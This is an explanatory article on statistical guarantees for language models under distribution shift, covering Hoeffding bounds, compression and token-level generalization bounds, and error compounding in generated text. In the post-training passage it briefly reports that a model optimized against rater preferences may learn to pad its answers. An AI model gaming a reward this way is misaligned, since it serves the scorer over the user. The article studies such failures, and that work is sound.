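# Statistical guarantees for pretrained models under distribution shift

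## What a statistical guarantee says and what counts as a new input

A statistical guarantee is a proven limit on a machine-learning model's error, usually its average error, on new inputs. The proof relies on a sample of inputs with known correct answers and on an assumption about how that sample relates to future inputs, usually that both come from the same source. This assumption is a poor fit for large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train them on text from the internet and elsewhere, and people then use them in situations that the text covers little or not at all. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

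### How developers make a language model

A language model takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text and computes the model's log loss at each position, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. Log loss is measured in nats. It is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 nats if it gave a probability of one in a hundred. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss, so truth and usefulness affect the result only to the extent that they help predict text.

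Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. A deployed assistant must also answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, stresses that the pretraining objective does not require this. Developers therefore add post-training, in which the model learns to imitate chosen example answers and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. In one common recipe, raters say which of two answers they prefer, developers fit a reward function $r$ to those comparisons, and training then maximizes the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the starting model. Zhao derives the exact optimum, in which the new probability of an answer is its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer's reward is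 $5\beta$ higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's therefore rises by a factor of about 150. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula gives an idea of how far a post-trained model can move from its base model.

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, from July 2026, describes one such model's training data as a mix of openly available online material, public and private datasets, and synthetic text written by other models, with deduplication and filtering. Nobody drew this mix at random. The training distribution in theoretical work is a probability distribution from which such data might have come, so it is already an idealization.

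### The simplest guarantee

Each input $x$ has a correct answer $y$, and the pairs follow some distribution $P$. For a fixed model $f$, the loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on one pair. The risk of $f$ under $P$, written $R_P(f)$, is the expected loss on a new pair from $P$. A tester cannot observe the risk, only the average loss on $n$ pairs, written $\hat R(f)$. The link between the two is easiest to prove when the pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from $P$ and no draw influences another.

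Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves the plainest case, for a single model that does not depend on the sample and a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This form of Hoeffding's inequality (1963) bounds risk, with high probability, by a measurable quantity plus a margin, and most later guarantees have the same form. A two-sided bound uses $2/\delta$ in place of $1/\delta$. With 10,000 held-out examples, $\delta = 0.05$, and a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the two-sided margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} = 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the model got 8% of the examples wrong, its true error rate lies between roughly 6.6% and 9.4%, at 95% confidence.

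The formula doesn't include the size of the model or the number of possible inputs, so it works as well for a language model as for a coin. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) calculates the sample size needed to test how a language model ranks pairs of answers, and finds that about 738 independent pairs are enough for a margin of 5 points at 95% confidence. A margin of a tenth of a point would take about 1.8 million pairs. Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra examples than narrowing the margin. With 10,000 examples, cutting the chance of error from one in twenty to one in a million widens the margin to only 2.7 points.

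The short proof shows where the assumptions are used. The losses $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ have a common mean $\mu$. For any $\lambda > 0$, the chance that the measured average overshoots $\mu$ by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}$ times the expected value of $e^{\lambda \sum (Z_i - \mu)}$. This follows from Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times its mean. The losses are independent, so that expected value is a product of $n$ factors. Because each loss lies between 0 and 1, no factor exceeds $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The resulting bound, $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n \varepsilon}$, is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. By symmetry, the same bound holds for undershooting. Setting the bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin.

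If 10,000 examples are held out and i.i.d., and the loss is always between 0 and 1, then the measured average loss is within 1.4 points of the true average at 95% confidence. The guarantee may not hold if any of these conditions fails.

"Held-out" means that the examples played no part in producing or choosing the model. Seldin illustrates what goes wrong otherwise with rules that predict, from a student's ID number, whether the student's birthday falls on an odd or an even day. If the sample covers at most half of the students, some rule fits every sampled student perfectly but can only guess about the rest, so its true error is at least a quarter. A test set becomes less reliable in the same way when people keep picking models by their scores on it. Choosing the best of $M$ models introduces $\ln M$ into the formula, and with 1,000 candidates the 1.4 points become about 2.3. Bounds that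 start from the training loss, including compression bounds, need a similar correction for all the models that training could have picked. A simpler problem for a model trained on much of the internet is that the test questions may have been in its training text.

The i.i.d. assumption fails more often than evaluation reports indicate. For example, 10,000 sentences from 50 books are not independent draws, because sentences from the same book share a subject and a style. If every example were a copy of the first, the effective $n$ would be 1, and adding more copies would not bring the average loss any closer to the risk.

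Log loss, which pretraining uses, does not meet the condition "between 0 and 1" because it has no maximum. A model can give the right token a probability arbitrarily close to zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which derives a one-sided Hoeffding limit for a fine-tuned language model, notes that the measured quantity must be bounded. The margin grows in proportion to the range, so if the log loss is capped at 10 nats, the 1.4 points become 0.14 nats. Without a cap, the inequality gives no guarantee.

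The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test set, since the model's risk is a fixed number. Up to one test set in twenty may give an estimate of that risk that is off by more than the margin, and we can't tell from a test set whether it is one of these.

Finally, "the true one" is the average under $P$, the distribution that supplied the test examples. To apply the figure to actual use, the tester must assume that future inputs also come from $P$. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on the Wall Street Journal and then used on Twitter. Its accuracy may change dramatically even though both are in English.

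### Four ways for inputs to be new

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early statement of distribution shift as a safety problem, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) made this last assumption one of their five research problems about accidents in AI systems. Their running example is a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on factory floors could do a lot of harm in an office, and if the office has pets, which the robot has never seen, it may try to wash them with soap. They were also concerned about systems that perform badly without any sign of it. Speech recognizers trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their mistakes, as some of the paper's authors had seen. A safety check that is itself a trained model can fail undetected in the same way. They therefore wanted systems that often perform well under the new distribution and can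 detect when they are performing badly.

Write $Q$ for the deployment distribution, the one that governs inputs in use. Zhao splits the risk that matters into two parts,

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P \to Q}(f),$$

where the second term is the price of changing distributions. The equation holds by definition, since $\Delta$ is whatever makes it balance. Hoeffding's inequality and its relatives control the first term, and a limit on the second has to come from some assumption about how $Q$ differs from $P$.

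The mildest difference, called covariate shift, is a change in how often each input occurs while the right answer to each stays the same. Imagine a model that errs on 1% of everyday questions and 30% of questions about drug doses. If dosing questions make up 1% of the test data, its measured error rate is about 1.3%. In a hospital where they make up half of the traffic, the same model errs 15.5% of the time, even though the original test was sound. A tester who knows the new frequencies can reweight the old results, but only if the right answers have stayed the same. Amodei and colleagues call that assumption very strong and untestable, and think being untestable is the worse problem for safety.

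The relation between inputs and correct answers can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, according to Anthropic. If an election that autumn replaces the holder of some public office, the training data will support the wrong answer to a question about who holds it. The question is still worded the same way and may be asked just as often, and the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

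Other inputs lie outside the support of the training distribution, meaning that it gives them zero probability. Requests to use a software interface designed after the cutoff are a reasonable example. Zhao proves an impossibility result for such inputs. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occur in training but do occur in deployment, and imagine two worlds whose correct yes-or-no answers differ on every input in $A$ and agree everywhere else. The training data are identical in both worlds, so the same training procedure produces the same model, which is wrong on each input in $A$ in one world or the other. Its error rates on $A$ in the two worlds add up to 100%, so in at least one world it is wrong at least half the time. More training data of the old kind would not help, and neither would a larger model. The proof shows that nobody can promise good behavior on $A$ from the training data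 alone, without an assumption about how the new cases resemble the old. It does not show that models behave badly on such inputs. Almost any string of text has some tiny probability, so for text the edge of the support is blurry, and in practice the problem arises where the training probability is negligible.

A model can also cause the shift itself. Seldin mentions a system that predicts congestion on a network link. Once the operator reroutes traffic based on the predictions, they are no longer true. A language model changes its own input whenever it writes more than one token, since its earlier tokens become part of that input, and after an odd beginning it may be continuing a text unlike any in its training data. Post-training causes a slower shift. Raters compare answers from one model, optimization turns it into another that writes different answers, and the reward function then has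 to score text of a kind the raters may never have seen. Zhao points out that if the raters tended to prefer detailed answers, the optimized model may learn to pad. Users also adapt their prompts to the model, and its outputs can end up in later training data. $Q$ therefore changes over time and depends partly on $f$, so a test result from last month measures performance only on last month's inputs.

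### Average case and worst case

A bound on risk limits the average loss under a distribution but does not determine which inputs the losses fall on. Suppose the model passes all 10,000 of its tests. The one-sided inequality still allows a failure rate of up to 1.2%, which would be 12,000 failures a day at a million requests a day. Sharper inequalities for rare events lower that figure considerably, but none lowers it to zero. This hardly matters for a spelling checker, but it matters very much for a system that could do quick and irreversible damage, such as the autonomous agent that Amodei and colleagues imagine overloading a power grid because it wrongly but confidently perceives a shortage in one region. The operator of such a system needs some assurance that it will never fail too badly, even on unfamiliar inputs and even with small probability, and a good average on the training distribution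 does not provide that.

Under a worst-case guarantee, the loss stays below a stated level for every input in a stated set. No amount of average-case evidence can establish this. The difference is clearest when an attacker finds one bad input and sends it repeatedly, however rare it was in the test data.

Zhao defines risk under shift as a compromise between the two, taking the average loss within each of several possible deployment environments and then the worst of those averages. The result depends on which environments are on the list. If the list includes environments with arbitrary right answers, no model can do well on it, and a short list may leave out the shift that actually occurs. Choosing the list therefore requires a judgment about the world that can't be derived mathematically.

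### Three questions to put to any guarantee

A statistical guarantee holds for a particular distribution. A figure measured on held-out text from the training mix applies to $P$. To get one for $Q$ directly, a tester can sample real deployment traffic, and the figure holds as long as that traffic doesn't change.

A guarantee has to specify which quantity it covers, because low log loss, few wrong answers and little harm are different things. The harm from a wrong answer also depends on who bears it. Seldin gives the example of a fire alarm for which a needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000. Two alarms with the same error rate can have very different expected costs, and the better choice may change if the house is worth 10,000,000.

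A statistical guarantee applies to a particular model. A theorem about a base model does not automatically apply to the assistant that post-training produces from it. The assistant can also have several versions. Anthropic evaluates snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, as well as the final model with safeguards on. A guarantee for one version is evidence about the others only if someone can explain how they are related.

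## Bounds proved for text like the training text

A generalization bound limits a model's risk using its training loss instead of its loss on held-out examples. This is harder because training selects the model for its low training loss. The generalization gap is the difference between the risk and the training loss. A held-out test is usually a more reliable guide to risk than a bound on this gap, but researchers still want such a bound because it could explain why a model with billions of parameters predicts new text about as well as its training text.

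### Why counting parameters doesn't work

Choosing the best of $M$ models adds $\ln M$ to Hoeffding's formula. A network with 124 million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{1.98 \text{ billion}}$ possible settings, so $\ln M$ is about 1.4 billion. The margin for an error rate would drop below 100% only with about 690 million independent documents. OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that many of these studies use, has about 9 billion tokens, so dividing it into that many documents would leave about 13 tokens in each.

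Classical theory replaces $\ln M$ with subtler measures of flexibility. The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way, and Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random labels. These measures don't help either. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, point out that neural networks are often flexible enough to fit training data with random labels. The training error is then zero, while the error on new data is no better than chance. A bound that depends only on the class of models gives the same gap for real labels as for random ones, so it has to be large enough to cover random labels. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes most of the problem to the enormous number of parameters.

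### Description length in place of parameter count

Compression bounds depend on the particular model that training found. Suppose someone can write down the model $f$ in $L(f)$ bits, using a code fixed before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_P(f) \le \hat R(f) + B\sqrt{\frac{L(f)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $R_P(f)$ is the risk under the training distribution, $\hat R(f)$ is the training loss, $B$ is the width of the range of possible losses, and $n$ is the number of independent training examples. The factor $\ln 2$ converts bits to nats.

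The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each possible model and divides the total failure probability $\delta$ unevenly among them, giving model $f$ the share $\delta \cdot 2^{-L(f)}$. If no description in the code is the beginning of another, these shares add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound holds for all the models at once, including the one that training produces.

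Few models have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the noise in a large sample by luck. Random labels are a good check on the formula. Recording $n$ random yes-or-no labels takes $n$ bits, so a model that has memorized them needs a description of about that length. The margin is then 0.59, which is large enough to cover the true error rate of 0.5. A model with the same training error and a description of $n/100$ bits would have a margin of about 0.06.

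The formula is a simple relative of the PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC means "probably approximately correct"). These bounds start from a prior, a distribution over models fixed in advance, and their penalty grows with the KL divergence between the distribution that training produces and the prior. Here the weights $2^{-L(f)}$ act as the prior. They are a computable substitute for the universal prior, which weights each model by the length of its shortest possible program. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses PAC-Bayes bounds to certify language models that act as judges.

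### The first bounds better than guessing

Lotfi and colleagues computed the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. To keep $B$ finite for log loss, they smoothed the predictions. The smoothed model gives each token $1-\alpha$ times its original probability plus $\alpha/V$, where $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, so no token's probability can fall below $\alpha/V$. For GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, $\alpha = 0.1$ caps the loss at 13.1 nats and adds at most 0.11 nats to the loss on any token.

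The researchers used whole documents as the examples because tokens within a document depend on each other. This made $n$ small, so the description of the model had to be very short. They therefore trained a 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, but restricted how training could change its weights. The weights start at random values that anyone can regenerate from a seed. Training adjusts only a much shorter list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the weights. The description needs to contain little more than this list, with each number rounded to one of a few levels.

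The resulting bound was 8.4 nats per token, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly over the vocabulary. (The paper reports bits, and one bit is 0.69 nats.) For a model of the same size without the restriction, the formula gave 49 nats.

However, the restriction made the model much worse. Its loss on validation text was 7.3 nats, compared with 3.0 for the ordinary model. A loss of 7.3 nats is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 1,500 tokens at every step, and 3.0 nats to choosing among about 20. The restricted model often wrote ungrammatical text. Still, its bounds reflect some structure in language. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the one for guessing the next token exactly became vacuous.

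### Counting tokens instead of documents

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) showed how to use each token as an example in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. The difference between the loss on a token and the loss expected at that position, given all the earlier text, is zero on average, whatever that text was. Azuma's inequality gives a bound like Hoeffding's on the sum of these differences, even though the tokens are not independent, so the $n$ in the formula becomes the number of tokens.

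With billions of examples, the description can be much longer, so it was enough to quantize a finished model, meaning to round its weights so that each needs only a few bits. A quantized GPT-2 with 124 million parameters got a bound of 5.3 nats and still wrote fluent text. Markov chains, which predict the next token from counts of short token sequences, got a bound of 7.3 nats at best. The GPT-2 bound therefore certifies more than knowledge of which words tend to follow each other.

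They then applied the method to LLaMA2, a family of models from Meta, using the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the bound was 3.0 nats for the model with 7 billion parameters and 4.3 for the one with 70 billion, compared with 10.4 for random guessing. (A summary table in the paper lists 4.4 nats for the larger model, apparently taken from the row for its chat version.) These were the first non-vacuous bounds for models used in practice.

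The larger model has the worse bound even though it predicts better. Its description takes about 140 billion bits, so the square root in the formula is about 0.20, compared with 0.064 for the smaller model. If the loss has a range of 10 nats, the penalty is about 2.0 nats for the larger model and 0.6 nats for the smaller one. A bound of this kind can't explain why larger models do better on new text.

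### Using the variance of the loss

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the token-level bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* by measuring how much the loss varies. Azuma's inequality uses only the range of the loss, so it allows for large swings at every token. If most losses stay near the level expected from the preceding text, their average approaches the average expected loss in fewer tokens.

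Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the number of bits per parameter after quantization. The description length per token, in nats, is about

$$C = \frac{N}{D}\, b \ln 2.$$

The theorem states that, with high probability, some smoothed version of the quantized model has an expected loss per token of at most

$$\hat R(f) + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \big(\hat R(q) - \hat R(f)\big),$$

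where $\hat R(f)$ is the original model's training loss, $\hat R(q)$ is the quantized model's, and $\Sigma$ measures the variation of the loss. The leading penalty is now proportional to $C$ instead of $\sqrt C$, which helps because $C$ is well below 1.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. They round $C$ to 1/9 and use 0.1 for both $\Sigma$ and the loss added by quantization.

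| Term | What it accounts for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | length of the description | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt C$ | variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | smoothing | 0.47 |
| $\hat R(q) - \hat R(f)$ | rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

(Without rounding, $C$ is 0.104 and the total is 1.7.) The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8. Guessing would give 10.8, so the bound is far from vacuous, but it is still loose. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to choosing evenly among about 7 tokens, and 3.8 nats to about 45. A longer training run, with 200 tokens per parameter and the same $\Sigma$ and quantization cost, would reduce the gap to below 0.4 nats.

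The experiments tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters whose training data are public. They excluded the largest model because quantization failed on it. For the other models, the bound fell as the models grew, and so did the training loss, the variation and the loss added by quantization. But the two largest terms in the table depend on $C$, which is constant when the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed. At the 4 bits per parameter used in the experiments, these terms come to 2.0 nats for a model of any size.

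### Describing the training instead of the weights

Quantization uses the same number of bits for every parameter, whether or not it holds anything learned from the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a model by recording what someone would need to repeat its training.

The method uses two models, a teacher and a student, which start out identical. The teacher trains on real text. At each step, the student generates a list of candidate batches of text, using a random number generator with a known seed. A selection rule accepts one candidate so that the accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that batch. The record contains only the accepted batch's position in the list. Anyone with the student's starting weights, the seed, the training procedure and the recorded positions can regenerate every batch and reproduce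 the student exactly, without the teacher or the real text.

Recording a position takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions. If the distributions are nearly the same, almost any candidate is suitable and the position takes very few bits to record. If the teacher has just learned something that the student hasn't, suitable candidates are rare and the position is a large number. The total length therefore depends on how much the two distributions differ at each step, and not directly on the number of parameters.

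A bound requires only that a short description exists. Producing the record itself would be infeasible for large batches, because the number of candidates to search grows exponentially with the KL divergence. Qiu and colleagues instead calculate its length by drawing batches directly from the teacher, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove a limit on how much the actual length can differ from the calculated one, and estimate the difference at under 1% for a model with 100 million parameters.

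For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the description takes about 1 bit per parameter. With that figure and no quantization penalty, the worked example's gap of 1.8 nats would shrink to about 0.7 nats. On FineWeb, a collection of web text, the new bound is tighter than the bound from 4-bit quantization for models of up to a billion parameters, even assuming that quantization does no damage. The paper's smallest stated gap is 0.26 nats, for a model with 247 million parameters. That gap isn't comparable with gaps per token, because the model predicts single characters from a set of 96, and uniform guessing would give a loss of only 4.6 nats.

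The new bound tightens with scale because larger models learn more from each token, so the student follows the teacher more closely and needs less correction. In the experiments, excluding the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of model size. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, $C$ falls at the same rate, reducing the two large terms of the bound. The gap would vanish if this trend continued forever, but the evidence extends only to about a billion parameters, and the theorem doesn't imply that the trend continues.

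A model's description also gets longer when the model trains on the same data repeatedly. In a run on 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling with each pass, but the bound was tightest after about one pass. Measuring the description by quantization couldn't have shown this, because the number of parameters never changed.

### Two other ways to measure complexity

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) count features in the model's internal activity, without changing its weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The bound includes a penalty that depends on how many of the dictionary's features the data ever activate, plus the measured difference in loss between the original model and the approximation.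 For Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the bound is 9.4 nats, compared with 12.5 for guessing.

This bound uses 70,000 held-out sequences, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that plain Hoeffding would give a tighter one. From their figures, the Hoeffding bound would be less than 5 nats. They reasonably defend their method as an explanation of why the model generalizes, but Hoeffding is the better choice for anyone who only wants a guarantee.

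Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a bound that depends only on the Rényi entropy of the data, not on the model. This entropy measures how widely the distribution is spread over different examples. The amount of data required grows with the exponential of the entropy, which is prohibitive for text. If each token carries 1.5 nats of real unpredictability, a 100-token passage has an entropy of at least 150 nats, which corresponds to $e^{150}$, or about $10^{65}$, passages. The proof also doesn't cover training methods that use randomness, including stochastic gradient descent and Adam, the standard ways to train neural networks.

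### What exactly is bounded

The compression bounds apply to a stand-in for the model people use. Lotfi, Finzi and Kapoor and their colleagues bound the loss of a compressed and smoothed model. Qiu and colleagues bound the loss of a smoothed student, and their guarantee doesn't cover the teacher, which was trained on the real text. Smoothing, unlike quantization, is uncommon in practice. In the worked example $\alpha$ is about 0.1, so the certified model would write a completely random token about one time in ten. The bound doesn't carry over to the model without smoothing, because that model's log loss has no upper limit.

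The token-level bounds also concern an unusual average. For a training text $x_1, \dots, x_D$, they limit

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p(X_k \mid x_{<k})\,\big|\,x_{<k}\big],$$

where $p$ is the stand-in's probability for the next token. Everything before position $k$ stays as it was in the training data, and only the token $X_k$ is drawn afresh. Suppose a training page begins with "The meeting took place in". The theorem covers the other words that might have come next, such as a different city. It does not cover a new page that begins in some other way. The older document-level bound does cover new documents from the same source, but only for the crippled model.

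Lotfi and colleagues argue that the restricted average is still informative because many different tokens could follow most contexts, so a model can't do well just by remembering the one that did. To test this, they estimated the average for GPT-2 models of several sizes, using LLaMA2-7B to generate the new tokens because the next word of a real web page can't be redrawn. They found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other language tasks. This is weak evidence, because the models belong to one family and almost anything that improves with size would correlate with accuracy. Their argument is stronger for antibody design, where biologists start from known sequences and change individual positions, so fixed contexts match how the model is used.

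All of these results apply to text from the source that supplied the data. For LLaMA2 that source is Amber, because Meta did not disclose its training data. None of the theorems covers how much worse a model performs on text from a different distribution.

These bounds also give little information about post-trained models. Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA2, and these were slightly worse, at 3.1 nats instead of 3.0 for the smallest model. But they only limit how badly the chat model predicts web text, and people don't use it for that. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) directly covers one kind of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

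Finally, the pretraining bounds limit only prediction error. The loss in these theorems measures how well a model predicts text from elsewhere, but a person who chats with the model sees text that the model wrote. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant. Drawing conclusions about generated text from a low prediction loss requires a separate argument.

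## What low prediction loss implies about a model's outputs

To relate a model's prediction loss to the text it generates, we have to compare the distribution $P$ that the training text came from with the distribution $\hat p$ that the model samples from.

### Loss, entropy and divergence

For a text $y$ from $P$, the expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\ln \hat p(y)] = \mathbb{E}_P[-\ln P(y)] + \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ln\frac{P(y)}{\hat p(y)}\right].$$

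A model's expected log loss equals the entropy of the text, which is the unpredictability no model can remove, plus the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which gives the chain rule

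$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat p) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\hat p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\big]$$

for a text of $T$ tokens. A small gap at each token therefore adds up to a large gap over a long text.

Pinsker's inequality converts this divergence into a statement about outputs. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, such as "the text contains a false statement". It never exceeds 1, and Pinsker's inequality limits it to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, the limits are:

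| Tokens | KL divergence (nats) | Pinsker's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.24 |

From 200 tokens on, the inequality gives no information. Two hypothetical models show that the true distance at 1,000 tokens could be almost anything. The first is perfect except that at every token it assigns 1% of its probability to a symbol that never occurs in real text. Its gap is 0.01 nats per token, or about 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, and only about one in 23,000 of its 1,000-token texts is free of the symbol. The second is perfect except that it produces one kind of text, which makes up 1% of the data, $e^{1000}$ times too rarely. Its divergence is also about 10 nats, yet its output is almost indistinguishable from real text.

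The gap of 0.01 nats is hypothetical. Developers can measure only the loss, which is the sum of the gap and the entropy of text, and nobody knows that entropy. The worked example in the previous section guaranteed a loss of 3.8 nats per token. Even if 2 of those nats were entropy, the remaining gap of 1.8 would make Pinsker's limit useless from the second token on.

### When a model reads its own output

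The expectations in the chain rule are over prefixes of real text, but when a model generates text, it continues its own output, where one mistake can make the next more likely.

Researchers in imitation learning have studied this problem since before language models were common. An imitation learner copies the recorded actions of an expert, such as a driver. Next-token prediction is a special case in which the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) recounts the classic result by Ross and Bagnell (2010) that if a learner errs at a rate $\varepsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, its total shortfall over $T$ steps can grow as $\varepsilon T^2$. The growth is quadratic because one error can spoil all the remaining steps. A learner that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erring at each step and never recovers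 loses on average about 5 steps of a 100-step task, but about 370 of a 1,000-step task.

Foster and colleagues prove that training on log loss can avoid this growth, given realizability, the assumption that some model in the class being trained equals the true distribution. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between whole texts,

$$D^2 = \sum_y \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{\hat p(y)}\big)^2,$$

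which lies between 0 and 2. If training picks the model with the lowest log loss from a finite class $\Pi$, using $n$ independent texts, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on the length $T$ because minimizing the summed log loss of the tokens is the same as maximizing the probability of whole texts. There is a second reason errors don't compound if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The expert and the learner then follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. We can therefore estimate how often the learner will go astray on its own from its behavior on the expert's recordings.

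If a score between 0 and 1 measures the quality of a text, the model's expected score is at most $D$ below that of real text. This guarantee doesn't weaken with length, but it depends on the size of the class $\Pi$. For the 124-million-parameter network from the previous section, $\ln|\Pi|$ is about 1.4 billion, and reducing $D$ to 0.1 would take about 275 billion texts. The result also assumes that the total score has a fixed range. If every step can earn a point and the expert acts partly at random, as writers do, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length with any learning method.

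Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate an expert on a simulated walking task and an Atari game, with episodes of different lengths. The gap between the expert's reward and the imitator's, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with episode length. Simplified experiments with text-generating transformers gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

Realizability is the weakest assumption, because a network of fixed size almost certainly can't equal the distribution of everything people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block et al., 2025) shows that without it, if the best model in the class has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the data, training on log loss can return a model whose squared distance is of the order of $\varepsilon^2 T$, however much data it uses. Here $T$ is the number of tokens in each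 text. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and $T$ is 1,000, the best model's expected quality is within 0.01 of real text, while the bound on the gap for the trained model is around 0.3, ignoring constants.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that minimizes a sum of separate per-token losses incurs the factor $T$ in the worst case, so changing the per-token loss doesn't remove it. Their worst case is unusual because the best model's error is exponentially small, a limit they note themselves, and because the model, unlike a transformer, shares no parameters between positions. A method that compares the probabilities of whole sequences avoids the factor, but it requires solving a much harder optimization problem. For one simple family of models, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The data contain enough information to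 prevent the error from building up, but extracting that information is computationally hard.

Real models drift. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared the entropy of the text a model generates with the model's log loss on human text. The two would be equal if $\hat p$ equaled $P$. They tested base models from four families, with about 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, short stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 128 tokens of human text, with samples limited to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly with position, while the entropy of the generated text rose steadily above it. Earlier work had linked such a rise to incoherent text.

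On prose, the calibration error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would still have about 80% of the error. For code the exponent was about −0.3, which would leave about 25%. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. In their simplified account, after a model writes a token that appeared only once in its training data, the rest of its output goes wrong. Such tokens become rarer as the training data grow, but very slowly for prose, because its word frequencies have a heavy tail. The account predicts the measured exponents fairly well, though on only three datasets.

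Chat assistants nevertheless write long, coherent answers. The usual remedies are to suppress improbable tokens during sampling and to fine-tune the model on instructions. In the experiments, lowering the sampling temperature (which makes probable tokens more probable) and instruction tuning both reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. An assistant's long answers are therefore stable partly because the assistant departs from the pretraining objective, and a theorem about low log loss can't explain that stability. Cao and colleagues prove that entropy can be corrected without raising log loss if another model can accurately predict the entropy of continuations, but their procedure is impractical.

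### Coverage of good answers

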